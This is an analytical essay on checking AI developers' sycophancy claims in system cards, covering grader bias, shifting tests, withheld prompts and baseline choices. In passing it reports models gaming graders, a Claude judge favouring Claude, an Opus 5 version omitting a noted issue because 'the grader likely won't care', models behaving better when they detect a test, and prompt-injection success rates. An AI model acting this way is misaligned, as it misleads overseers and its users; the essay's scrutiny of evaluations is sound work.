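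In the December post, Anthropic does not say how many transcripts people read when spot-checking the audit's judge, or how often they disagreed with it. Readers of the GPT-5 card have neither a scoring rule nor an error rate for OpenAI's sycophancy grader, so they can't tell whether the fall from 0.145 to 0.052 understates or exaggerates the improvement.

Claude models may also favour other Claude models when grading them. Anthropic tested for this by asking models to grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, sometimes naming Claude as the author and sometimes naming another developer's model. Mythos 5.1 scored the same transcripts 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told that Claude was the author. It was the first model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias of this kind.

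A bias of 0.1 is small on a ten-point scale, but it is two-thirds the size of a fall from 1.20 to 1.05. It would matter most when a Claude judge compares Claude with rival models, as could happen with Petri, the public version of the audit. When the judge compares two Claude models, both would probably benefit from the bias. Also, the judge for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 was Mythos 5, which showed no clear bias in this test.

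### What changes between cards

The audit has grown quickly. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, puts its size at about 1,150 scenarios and 2,300 sessions in April 2026. The next table compares the Opus 5 audit in July with the Mythos 5.1 audit in September.

| | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of sycophancy | Excessive praise, agreement or contrition, if unprompted | The same |
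| Scenarios | About 1,600 | About 2,100 |
| Sessions per model | About 3,200 | About 4,100 |
| Investigators | A Mythos model and Opus 4.8 without safeguards | Mythos 5, with and without safeguards |
| Judge | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5 |
| Added measures | Several, including bypassing human approval and condescension | Several, including sandbox escapes and motivated reasoning |

The definition and the judge stayed the same, but the other changes could still affect the sycophancy score. A different investigator may press harder for praise or play a less convincing user. Anthropic also added scenarios about sandbox escapes, which now count towards the sycophancy average because the judge scores every transcript on every measure.

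The audit changed again with the next release, Opus 5.5. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reports that it used roughly 2,000 scenarios, about as many as the audit for Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) mentions broader coverage of longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, so audits of similar size can contain different mixes of scenarios.

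OpenAI warns in the GPT-6 Astra card that readers should generally not treat scores from earlier cards as directly comparable with the new ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change over time. The warning concerns its tests of responses to harmful requests, but the reasons apply equally to sycophancy scores.

A card can also change after publication. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026 and revised it on three dates that month. On 22 September it replaced the model's scores on a test of medical conversations because it had set up the earlier runs incorrectly. It also updated some of its alignment tests and put new results for the model in an appendix. Anyone who copied the medical scores in the first week now has figures that OpenAI has withdrawn.

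Anthropic has made corrections too. One day after publishing the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company removed a quotation credited to the wrong Claude model. Later, in the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic disclosed that some runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier security tests by the outside company Gray Swan had let the models reason before answering. None of these corrections concerns sycophancy, but similar errors could affect a sycophancy figure. A checker should record the date they copied a number, keep a copy of the card, and look at the change log again before relying on the number.

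### Replacing a test without losing the comparison

Developers can reasonably answer complaints about changing tests by saying that they must be free to replace a bad test with a better one. OpenAI, for example, introduced harder tests of responses to harmful requests because models were scoring almost perfectly on the old ones. Anthropic similarly warns that, in security testing, fixed sets of known attacks can create "a false sense of security". A sycophancy test that looks only for gushing praise would need to be replaced if models had learned to flatter people by quietly agreeing with them.

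But a developer can improve a test and still preserve the comparison by running the old and new tests side by side for one release, on both the new model and its baseline. Readers can then see whether the new model scores better on both tests, and the developer can drop the old test after that.

Anthropic did this in the Mythos 5.1 card for prompt injection, an attack in which hidden instructions in a file or web page try to take control of a model. Gray Swan had built a stronger automated attacker for coding tasks, and Anthropic published results for both versions. These are the success rates with reasoning turned on and without one of Anthropic's additional safeguards:

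| | Old attacker | New attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |

With only the old result for Opus 5 and the new one for Fable 5.1, a reader might conclude that security had collapsed. With all six figures, it is clear that the new attacker is much stronger and that Fable 5.1 resists it better than Opus 5 does. The order of the models also changed, since Opus 5 had the lowest rate against the old attacker and the highest against the new one. (Anthropic says the gaps between Fable 5.1 and the other models largely reflect a safety system that passed many of its requests to an older model.)

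These figures also show that a single conversion factor would not work, because the success rate rose about sixfold for Fable 5.1, ninefold for Fable 5 and thirty-fourfold for Opus 5. If one model's score doubled on a new OpenAI sycophancy test, readers could not assume that gpt-5-main's score of 0.052 would also double.

Thousands of simulated sessions take computing time, and a developer may not want to publish a score that it now considers misleading, though it could label the old score as obsolete and explain why. Running the new test on the old model matters more than running the old test on the new model, because it lets readers compare the two models directly on the test that the developer now trusts. Anthropic already provides this comparison in its audit charts, which show recent older models next to the new one. Printing the averages below the charts would make the comparison easier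 to check.

### When Anthropic's own tests disagree

Opus 4.5 did very well in the audit but much worse in the prefilled test, in which the 4.5 models continued users' older conversations. Anthropic found that it corrected course in only 10 percent of those conversations, compared with 37 percent for Haiku 4.5.

Not every conversation needed correcting, but the result for Haiku 4.5 suggests how many did. If both models continued the same conversations, and the grader was right that Haiku's corrections were appropriate, then at least 37 percent needed one. Opus 4.5 would then have made at most about 27 percent of the necessary corrections (10 of every 37). This estimate fails if Haiku 4.5 pushed back where nothing was wrong and the grader approved anyway, which is possible because Anthropic says that Haiku's pushback could feel excessive in testing.

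The two results can both be right. In the audit, the tested model mostly writes its own side of the conversation, so a model that rarely starts flattering people will do well. In the other test, it takes over after an older model has already set the tone. Opus 4.5 may be good at avoiding sycophancy in a new chat but poor at stopping it in an existing one. The audit is more relevant to someone opening a new chat, and the other test to someone returning to a long conversation after an upgrade.

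Taking over from an older model does not fully explain the 10 percent result, however. In the matching test on suicide and self-harm, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91 percent of the time. The two tests used different conversations and grading, so their results are not directly comparable. But they suggest that Opus 4.5 can depart from an older model's approach when the danger is clear, and is less likely to do so when the user is merely enjoying too much agreement.

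Anthropic blamed the 10 percent result on a trade-off with warmth, and its later audits include measures that help readers look for that trade-off. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less sycophantic than earlier models but less warm than Mythos 5, and more discouraging or moralising. It reported that Opus 5 had a slightly more condescending tone than other recent models, though only Opus 4.8 scored higher for warmth. A buyer should read these measures together with the sycophancy score, since a model can avoid flattery by being unpleasant.

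More recently, tests of Mythos 5.1 also gave conflicting results. In the audit it was less sycophantic overall, but on MASK it was less honest under pressure than other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. Anthropic traced the drop to system prompts that told the model to support false claims, such as that aliens built the pyramids. Mythos 5.1 recognised that the claims were false but went along with them, partly because it judged that they would do little harm.

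That is a failure of honesty, but it isn't clearly sycophancy, because the pressure came from the system prompt rather than from a user who wanted agreement. Anthropic combines both kinds of pressure in one MASK score. Separate scores would show whether Mythos 5.1 had also become more willing to give in to users.

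## Working with test sets that have not been released

Most published sycophancy figures come from prompts that the developer has kept private. Often the developer has also withheld the scoring instructions, the models' responses and the number of prompts. Each omission rules out different checks, so it is worth asking for the four items separately.

| Withheld | Main cases | What an outsider cannot do |
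|---|---|---|
| Prompts | GPT-5's offline and online measurements; the full scenario list of Anthropic's internal audit; the real chats that Claude models continued | Rerun the test, see which kinds of flattery it provokes, or look for overlap with training |
| Scoring instructions | GPT-5; the full instructions to the judge in Anthropic's internal audit | Learn what a score counts, apply the same standard to new prompts, or measure the grader's errors |
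| Raw responses | All of the above, apart from excerpts that Anthropic chose to print | Score the same responses with another grader, or find the decisions that people would dispute |
| Sample size | GPT-5; Anthropic's figures from December 2025 | Work out how much of a difference could be luck |

If a developer will release only one of these, the scoring instructions are probably the most useful. An outsider can write new prompts and use the instructions to grade the replies by the developer's standard. Raw responses become more valuable with time, because people can still regrade them after the developer retires the model that produced them.

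### A more open test in the same system card

In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI disclosed much more about factual errors than about sycophancy. It ran one test for factual errors on private prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, and others on prompts from two public collections, LongFact and FActScore. LongFact contains AI-written questions that call for detailed answers about people, places or concepts, and FActScore contains requests for biographies of notable people.

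OpenAI used its o3 model to grade responses to the public prompts. First, o3 listed the relevant factual claims in a response. Then it took the claims in batches of ten, searched the web and marked each one true, false or unsure. An appendix contains the full instructions for both steps, including the changes for models that had no web access.

Readers can use these instructions to find weaknesses in the test. For example, the grader must list only claims related to a subject in the prompt, so it could miss a false aside about something else. It is also limited to three searches per claim, so it could miss an obscure error. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the company's sycophancy grader for similar weaknesses.

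Readers can also compare the private test with the public ones. OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking's rate of false claims was 65 percent lower than o3's on the private prompts, and that it made at least 80 percent fewer errors on the public prompts. The new model did better on both, though the size of the improvement depends on the prompts. An outsider can try to confirm the public result, but an exact rerun would be difficult because the web pages that o3 used may have changed. OpenAI reported no sycophancy results on public prompts.

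### Whether the reasons for secrecy hold up

Privacy is a good reason to withhold real chats. People tell chatbots about their marriages and illnesses, and removing names does not reliably hide who they are. This is enough to explain why Anthropic has not released the 37,657 conversations in its guidance study.

Privacy may not explain why OpenAI keeps its offline test secret. OpenAI says those prompts "resemble production traffic", which could mean that they are edited versions of real messages or that someone wrote them from scratch. Prompts written from scratch would contain nobody's secrets. Privacy also can't be the main reason Anthropic withholds its audit scenarios, since staff wrote most of them by hand. But Anthropic does start some audit sessions from its employees' real coding sessions, and some include copies of its internal code.

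Published prompts can also leak into training data, because developers train their models on text from the public web. A model may then memorize the answers to a mathematics test. A sycophancy test usually has no answer key, but web pages about it may describe what a good reply looks like, and a model could learn to behave well only on those prompts. Developers can filter their own tests out of their training data, although paraphrases and translations are harder to catch.

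One remedy is to publish part of a test and keep the rest secret, ideally with a neutral body. MASK, which tests honesty under pressure, has a public and a private part. Anthropic reported in the card for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, that the model lied on 3.1 percent of the public prompts, compared with 13.3 percent for Sonnet 4.6. Outsiders can rerun those prompts. If Sonnet 5 did better only because it had seen them in training data from the web, it should do worse on the private part, but Anthropic did not use that part.

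Developers can also argue that engineers will tune a model to any test they know. This is a good reason to hide a test from competitors, but it does not make the developer's own figure more trustworthy, because the developer's engineers already know the test.

In its instructions to a Claude model that reviewed a draft of the Opus 5 card, Anthropic mentions two further reasons for holding material back. It did not want to reveal competitively sensitive information or draw attention to ways of misusing its models. Misuse is hardly a concern with flattery, but competition might be if a good sycophancy test takes a long time to build.

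These reasons are much weaker for the other items:

- **Scoring instructions.** They contain no private conversations unless they quote some as examples. Leakage is a smaller worry too, since a model that learns from them what counts as flattery has learned roughly what the developer wants. Tuning is a more serious concern, because a model could learn to avoid the signs that the grader looks for while flattering people in other ways. But OpenAI accepted the same risk when it printed its instructions for grading factual errors.
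- **A few synthetic examples.** A developer can write these for publication and leave them out of the real test. None of the reasons then applies, and readers would at least see what kind of behaviour the test tries to provoke.
- **The sample size.** It exposes no user, teaches a model nothing and gives a competitor almost nothing to work with.

### When a model is trained towards its own test

OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5, so the model learned to produce replies that scored well. OpenAI then evaluated the finished model on messages that resembled real use, as the training conversations did. OpenAI does not say whether the evaluation used a different grader from the one used in training.

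If it was the same grader, or a similar one, the model may have learned the grader's blind spots. Suppose that a grader notices gushing praise but misses quiet agreement with a bad idea. In this invented example, training reduces the first and increases the second:

| Share of replies | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gushing praise, which the grader flags | 15% | 5% |
| Quiet agreement, which the grader misses | 5% | 12% |
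| All sycophantic replies | 20% | 17% |

The developer would report that sycophancy had fallen by two-thirds, from 15 to 5 percent, when it had fallen by only 15 percent. New prompts would not reveal the problem if the same grader scored the replies. If OpenAI used one grader for both its offline and online measurements of GPT-5, both would miss the same kinds of sycophancy, and the online measurements would support the offline result less than their use of real traffic suggests.

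Both companies have seen models exploit graders in settings unrelated to sycophancy. In its discussion of deception, OpenAI says that models in training may learn to "'trick' fallible graders". Anthropic reviewed summaries of about 1.5 million training episodes for Opus 5 and found some in which the model tried to satisfy what it guessed were the grading criteria instead of doing the task. OpenAI may well have kept its training and evaluation graders separate, but it would have been useful for it to say so.

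In the cards for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, Anthropic says that its alignment evaluations do not share tooling, prompts or "fine-grained scenario designs" with training, apart from clearly marked exceptions. It also says that many of the evaluations cover behaviour that training does not directly target.

This is a meaningful commitment, but it has limits. Training and evaluation could still use the same broad kind of scenario, such as a user who argues with relationship advice. If the judge and a grader used in training were both Claude models, they could also miss the same problems, even with different instructions. The statement covers the alignment chapters of those two cards, so a checker should not assume it applies to Anthropic's posts of December 2025 and April 2026.

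Outsiders cannot confirm that Anthropic kept training and testing separate, or find out whether OpenAI did, because they would have to compare the test with the training data. Anthropic did have Claude Mythos 5 compare a near-final draft of the alignment chapter in the Opus 5 card with internal records and discussions. Mythos 5 reported no misrepresentations in the findings it checked, but it did report that the draft understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them. Anthropic revised the chapter in response. This was a useful extra check, but Anthropic's own model carried it out, and the published summary does not mention overlap between the test and the training data.

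### Tests that the model recognises

A test that played no part in training can still mislead because of evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic described evaluation awareness as "concerningly high" in Sonnet 5, which voiced suspicions of being tested in about 6 percent of audit transcripts, mostly in the most extreme scenarios. In one blatant fraud scenario, its reasoning referred to a simulated environment.

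Because a model may suspect it is being tested without saying so, Anthropic also measured awareness in two other ways. First, it compared the model's internal activity on prompts about being tested or monitored with its activity on similar prompts about other things, then looked for the same difference in audit transcripts. Second, it asked the model at the end of a transcript how likely the conversation was to be synthetic. For each method, Anthropic calculated how often an audit transcript scored higher than a real one, with 50 percent being no better than chance.

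Both methods worked best on fully invented scenarios, in which another AI model simulated the user and every tool. This is a concern for sycophancy testing, which relies heavily on invented conversations. The first method could not distinguish scenarios built from real sessions from the sessions themselves, but the second could. However, Anthropic compared the invented scenarios with its employees' coding sessions, not with ordinary chats. Some of the difference the methods detected may have been between conversation and coding, so the results do not show how easily Sonnet 5 would recognize a simulated user seeking praise.

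Opus 5, released a month later, voiced such suspicions less often than Sonnet 5, and Anthropic does not know why. But a model that rarely mentions tests may still be very good at spotting them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that an early version of Opus 5 mentioned a possible test in 9.8 percent of runs in one evaluation and 2.8 percent in another. When the institute asked it to tell real transcripts from synthetic copies, it was right 95 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for Opus 4.7.

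Anthropic found examples of unspoken awareness using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. In one task, an early version of Opus 5 was auditing expenses and noticed that two rules would count the same receipt twice. It wrote in its reasoning that it would include both charges and mention the overlap. At that point the tool produced the phrase "the grader likely won't care", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The final report included both charges but did not mention the overlap.

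It is less clear how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its results. Anthropic said in June that it had seen only modest effects on behaviour. In November, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by a researcher writing as peralice (2026), reported a large effect. The experiment gave models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The comparison used a single task, and peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative.

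That experiment was about cheating, but a checker could adapt it by sending a model the same sycophancy prompts with and without such a line. If the model flattered much less when told about the test, its published scores might understate how much it flatters in ordinary use. A small difference would be harder to interpret, because the model might have recognised the test without being told.

Even if a test is kept secret, a model can recognise it as a test when the story is too neat or the user too extreme. Publishing the test adds the risk that the model will remember the exact prompts. Prompts taken from real conversations are probably harder to recognise, but developers also have the best reason to withhold them.

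### How common these gaps are

Like many other figures that AI developers publish, sycophancy figures are hard to check. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) summarises a review by the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute. The centre's researchers compared that system card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models.

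Simula concluded that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. Some depended on internal testing frameworks or proprietary methods, and others required very large computing budgets or settings that the public service did not offer. Releasing the prompts would therefore solve only part of the problem. Simula reports similar practices across the industry and credits Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI and Google about comparisons with competitors and about test material found in training data. However, it also says Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about such material.

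In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) measured reporting gaps on a much larger scale. They combined public records from leaderboards, evaluation software and direct contributions into a set of about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They checked who had reported each result and whether the record included the settings needed to rerun it.

Of the 49,865 pairings of a model with a benchmark, 98.2 percent had results from only one party, so there was usually no second result to compare with the first. The one party was often an independent tester rather than the model's developer.

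Most records also lacked basic settings. Reuel and colleagues looked for the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, the maximum length of an answer, and, for tests of AI agents, some further details. At least one required item was missing in 96.5 percent of cases. For 180 pairings, they could compare a developer's report with an outsider's. The developers' records contained none of the required settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6 percent of them on average.

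OpenAI gives neither the temperature nor the level of reasoning effort in the sycophancy section of the GPT-5 card. The UK AI Security Institute gives both in its contribution to the Opus 5 card. It also says that it ran the tests without external safety filters, and it reports one result as 2 cases out of 1,482.

A second report does not always show whether the first was right. Reuel and colleagues examined 181 cases where different organisations had reported the same measure, and found that the results differed by more than their 5 percent threshold in 94 of them. The threshold does not account for chance variation, and the organisations may have used different settings, so a gap does not show that either was wrong. Of all pairings with more than one reporting party, only 7.2 percent showed such a gap.

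The study found that developers were the only source for 0.8 percent of safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1 percent of benchmarks for AI agents. That greater independence is encouraging, but it depends on outsiders having a test they can run, and they do not have OpenAI's sycophancy test or the full version of Anthropic's audit.

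## Checking the baseline behind a percentage

A percentage reduction depends on the old model's score as much as on the new one's. Even without seeing the test prompts, a checker can ask whether the developer published the old score, which model and version it came from, and whether the choice of prompts put the old model at a disadvantage.

### From a percentage to scores and back

In OpenAI's offline test of GPT-5, the change from 0.145 to 0.052 can be described as a fall of 0.093, a 64 percent reduction or a 2.8-fold improvement. In a press release, a developer will usually choose whichever sounds largest.

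Anyone can turn a percentage into a ratio. A fall of 69 percent, OpenAI's online result for free users, leaves 31 percent of the old rate, so the old rate was about 3.2 times the new one. The number of replies affected depends on the unpublished starting rate:

| Rate before | Rate after a 69% fall | Sycophantic replies avoided per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.1% | 69 |
| 1% | 0.31% | 7 |

Someone who gets 20 replies a day would avoid more than one flattering reply a day in the first case and about one a week in the second.

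Journalists sometimes read a relative reduction as if it gave the remaining rate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that an update had cut undesired responses in conversations related to mental health by 65 to 80 percent. In an article titled *ChatGPT*, the German news site heise online concluded that more than 20 percent of responses still fell short. That would be right only if every response had fallen short before the update. If 10 percent had fallen short before, 2 to 3.5 percent would afterward.

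The percentage change also depends on whether the developer counts good replies or bad ones. If the share of good replies rises from 97 to 99 percent, a developer can report 2 percent more good replies or two-thirds fewer bad ones. A checker should convert both models' scores into failure rates before comparing the result with a sycophancy figure, where lower is better.

### Who chose the old model

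OpenAI says in the GPT-5 card that it compares gpt-5-main with GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking with o3, the previous reasoning model. It does this in its deception tests, where o3 is the only baseline. But the sycophancy table compares both new models with GPT-4o and has no score for o3. OpenAI had withdrawn an April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it flattered users.

GPT-4o is the natural baseline for gpt-5-main. It had been ChatGPT's main model, people had complained about its flattery, and many users were moving from it to GPT-5. OpenAI says it used the most recent GPT-4o, which should rule out the withdrawn version.

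The case is weaker for gpt-5-thinking, because people who switched from o3 can't tell whether the new model is less sycophantic. Its score of 0.040 would be an improvement of 11 percent, not 72 percent, if o3 had scored 0.045, and an improvement of 80 percent if o3 had scored 0.200. OpenAI did publish both baselines for a test of short factual questions, where gpt-5-thinking's rate of false answers was 23 percent lower than GPT-4o's but only 13 percent lower than o3's.

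Anthropic compared Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.1, its previous leading model. This gives the three new models the same baseline, and probably a demanding one, since Anthropic had considered Opus 4.1's sycophancy very low. But many users of the smaller models would have been upgrading from Sonnet 4 or Haiku 3.5. Scores for those two models would show what changed for these users, and would help show how much of the fall in sycophancy came from the new generation rather than from comparing models of different sizes.

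A percentage reduction can change considerably with the model used as the baseline. The UK AI Security Institute's contribution to Anthropic's Opus 5 card reports how often a model's output did not match its reasoning in tests of research sabotage. The rate for Opus 5 was 1.6 percent, which is 90 percent lower than for Mythos 5, 70 percent lower than for Opus 4.8 and 41 percent lower than for Opus 4.7. All three percentages are correct, and the institute gives the rates behind them.

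The choice of baseline can even determine whether a model seems to have improved or worsened. In simulated conversations about self-harm, OpenAI found that 8.7 percent of GPT-5.5 Instant's messages broke its policy. The figure was 15.8 percent for GPT-5.1 Instant, 2.4 percent for GPT-5.2 Instant and 7.6 percent for GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI named GPT-5.3 Instant as the main baseline, although it could truthfully have advertised a 45 percent reduction since GPT-5.1 Instant. It also printed all four scores, so readers can see that the rate fell with GPT-5.2 Instant and has risen with each version since.

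### Baselines that change under the same name

Developers update models after launch, often without renaming them. OpenAI notes in the GPT-5 card, and again in later cards, that its figures for live models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from those it published at launch. For GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI says that it used the version shipped on 26 February 2026 and tested earlier models in their latest versions as of the launch.

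Using the latest version of the old model as the baseline makes sense for someone deciding whether to switch today, but it makes results harder to track over time, because the old model may have got better or worse since its own card came out.

The choice of baseline can change a percentage greatly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the 15 August and 3 October versions of ChatGPT's default model. On the new mental health test, the share of replies that complied with policy rose from 0.273 to 0.926. A later model that scored 0.950 on the same test would have 93 percent fewer failures than the August version but only 32 percent fewer than the October version, and a headline could call either version "GPT-5".

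OpenAI's medical test, HealthBench, may contain a less obvious example. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3 Instant's answers averaged 2,140 characters. In May, it reported an average of 1,724 characters and a lower score for the same model. OpenAI had updated how it ran the test, but GPT-5.2 Instant's answers stayed about the same length. A change in grading can't shorten answers, so OpenAI may have tested a later version of GPT-5.3 Instant or run it with different settings, but the cards don't include enough information to tell which. Before any adjustment for length, GPT-5.2 Instant's lead over GPT-5.3 Instant grew from 1.3 to 3.6 points.

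A checker should ask for the dates of both model versions. A dated snapshot is a steadier baseline, but only while the developer keeps it running, because checkers often can't access retired models.

### Prompts chosen because the old model failed

Developers like to build tests from their models' past mistakes, because a test that every model passes tells them nothing. But this can make a new model look better even when it isn't. Suppose that two models each flatter the user on 100 of the same 1,000 prompts, and that their lapses are unrelated. On average, the results would look like this:

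| | New model flatters | New model doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model flatters | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Old model doesn't | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Suppose two models each flatter on 100 prompts from the same pool, but only 10 of those prompts are the same for both. A developer who wants a hard test keeps only the 100 prompts on which the old model flattered. The new model flatters on 10 of them, so it looks 90 percent better, even though the two models flatter equally often across the whole pool. The test leaves out the 90 prompts on which only the new model flatters. If the developer had kept the new model's 100 failures instead, the old model would look 90 percent better.

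Running the old model again on the chosen prompts may help. If it flatters at random, on a different 100 prompts each time, it will flatter on only about 10 of the chosen ones in the rerun, and the false improvement will disappear. If it always flatters on the same prompts, it will flatter on all 100 again, and the false improvement will remain. Real models are probably in between. Two models from one developer are also likely to share some weaknesses, which makes the false improvement smaller. For example, if the new model flattered on 60 of the 100 prompts, it would look 40 percent better.

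In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied this kind of selection in tests of language understanding and common sense. They used each of 18 models in turn to remove the questions that were easy for it, then tested all the models on what was left. Stronger filtering models generally produced harder tests, but the ranking of the tested models depended on which model had done the filtering. Models did much worse on a test filtered by a model with the same pretrained base.

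Phang and colleagues also found that the filtered tests contained a disproportionate share of questions on which human annotators disagreed. A sycophancy test built from failures could have a similar problem, because it would include the grader's mistakes. In the earlier example, the imperfect grader flagged 12.5 percent of the old model's replies as sycophantic, but 4.5 percentage points of that were false alarms, or 36 percent of the flagged replies. Many of those false alarms may disappear by chance when a new model answers the same prompts, and the developer will count the drop as progress.

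OpenAI says that it built its mental health and emotional reliance tests around cases that existing models handled badly, and that error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI calls two older models' lower scores on a set of attack prompts "expected", because attackers had designed the prompts to beat earlier models.

The October 2025 update to GPT-5 shows how much results can differ between hard cases and ordinary use. OpenAI measured it in three ways, which give the following reductions in undesired responses once the compliance scores are converted into failure rates:

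| | Live traffic, against August GPT-5 | Automated test of hard cases, against the previous GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings of hard cases, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 94% | 42% |

The automated test shows a larger improvement than live traffic in two of the three areas, as we would expect if the choice of prompts had inflated the test's result. In the third area, the test shows a slightly smaller improvement. The two measurements also use different conversations and perhaps different grading, so we can't tell from the table how much of any gap comes from the choice of prompts.

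A developer can reduce the problem by using a model outside the comparison to choose the prompts. OpenAI did this in a test of gender stereotypes for GPT-5.5 Instant. It took prompts that had often produced biased replies from GPT-4o-mini and used them to compare three later models. The prompts were not chosen for the failures of any of those three, although a close relative of GPT-4o-mini might still be at a disadvantage.

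### What Anthropic's stress test shows

In Anthropic's April 2026 stress test, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when continuing relationship conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. The invented example applies only partly here, because Opus 4.6 also wrote new replies, so it did not fail automatically.

The meaning of the reduction depends on which models produced the failures Anthropic collected. The company refers to "prior generations of models" without listing them. If most of the conversations came from models older than Opus 4.6, they were probably about equally hard for both models. If many came from Opus 4.6, part of the reduction could be an artefact of the selection. The two examples Anthropic describes involve bad replies by Sonnet 4.6, which may share some of Opus 4.6's habits.

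Where Anthropic cut the conversations also matters. If it cut them just before the sycophantic reply, it gave both models a prompt that had already caused a failure, as in the invented example. If it cut them later, the history included the bad reply, and the test measured whether a model could recover. Anthropic designed the test to make changing direction hard, so it probably included at least some of the bad replies. Choosing conversations that have gone wrong is reasonable for a test of recovery.

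The result is good evidence that Opus 4.7 recovers more often than Opus 4.6 in the kinds of conversation where Claude used to go wrong. Anthropic found an improvement in personal guidance as a whole as well as on relationships. But the test can't reveal new weaknesses, because it couldn't include conversations in which only Opus 4.7 would flatter the user. Opus 4.7 was also trained on invented relationship conversations, so one would expect it to improve most on relationships.

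Anthropic gives two accounts of what looks like the same 2025 stress test, but they differ on how it chose the conversations. In its December post, Anthropic describes the set as unfiltered. In the Opus 4.5 card, it says that it chose conversations in which Claude had responded sycophantically and users seemed disconnected from reality, then tested new replies at 260 points in them. In both accounts, Haiku 4.5 did better than Opus 4.5, and Anthropic gives the same explanation.

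If the two accounts describe the same test and the card is right about how the conversations were selected, Opus 4.5's 10 percent is a worse result than it seemed, because most of the conversations probably needed correcting. In the card, Anthropic says improvements on this test probably reflect real changes in behaviour, but may apply only "in these specific contexts rather than overall".

The remedy is to add randomly chosen prompts and report the two results separately. In the invented example, each model would flatter on about 20 of 200 random prompts, and the supposed 90 percent improvement would disappear. Anthropic could draw a random sample from the conversations that users share through the feedback button. People who press that button are not typical users, but the sample would not be selected based on either model's failures. The random set would need to be larger than the hard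 one, because failures are rarer in it.

### Why successive reductions do not multiply

If one model halves its predecessor's sycophancy rate and the next model halves it again, the total reduction is 75 percent. This holds only if both comparisons use the same test, the same grader and the same version of the middle model.

OpenAI's mental health figures show how combining reported reductions can mislead. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) reports that GPT-5 reduced non-ideal responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25 percent compared with GPT-4o. In October, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 had reduced bad responses in difficult mental health conversations by a further 65 percent compared with the August version. Multiplying what remains after each step, 0.75 by 0.35, gives 0.26, so the updated GPT-5 should produce about 74 percent fewer bad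 responses than GPT-4o. But when clinicians compared those two models directly on 677 responses to challenging conversations, they found only 39 percent fewer.

All three figures could be right. The 65 percent comes from live traffic, while the clinicians judged hard cases by their own standards. Across the clinical reviews, they agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time. "Mental health emergencies" may also cover a different range of conversations. The 74 percent figure is not the result of any test.

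The same thing can happen when tests cover different kinds of sycophancy. Suppose a model gives undue praise in 10 percent of replies and abandons correct answers under pushback in another 10 percent. Its successor gives 80 percent less undue praise, and the developer reports that figure from a test of praise. The next model abandons half as many correct answers, and the developer reports a 50 percent reduction from a test of pushback. Multiplying the results suggests a 90 percent reduction, but sycophancy has fallen from 20 to 7 percent of replies, a 65 percent reduction. If the last model had also given more undue praise, neither test would have shown it.

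### Baselines to ask for

No single baseline answers every question, so it is worth asking a developer for scores from four:

- The direct predecessor, in the dated version that people were using just before the switch. This tells existing users what changed for them. For gpt-5-thinking it would be o3.
- A fixed old snapshot, which the developer scores again whenever it changes the test. This lets readers follow progress over several releases without multiplying percentages.
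- A competitor's model, since a large fall may only bring a developer level with its rivals. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic compares models from several developers on 362 simulated investigations each. It averages the scores of three judges, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which reduces the influence of any one judge's bias. It tested a preview of Opus 4.5, using a version of Petri that was still in development.
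- Human replies to the same prompts, which the grader scores without knowing who wrote them. People flatter each other too, so a score of zero may be unrealistic, or may even be a sign of coldness. OpenAI has used human baselines for other skills: 19 scientists with doctorates answered its questions about faulty laboratory protocols, and their consensus score of 54 percent beat every model it tested. If experienced advisers scored 0.050 on OpenAI's sycophancy test, gpt-5-main's 0.052 would look very good. If they scored 0.005, it would still have a long way to go.

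## Establishing which model an endpoint serves

To test a developer's claim, an outside checker needs endpoint access to both the new model and its baseline. The endpoint's name may not identify the version being served, because the developer can change the model without changing the name. Responses in the chat app may also differ from the endpoint's, because the app adds its own instructions, memory and filters.

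### Dated snapshots and moving names

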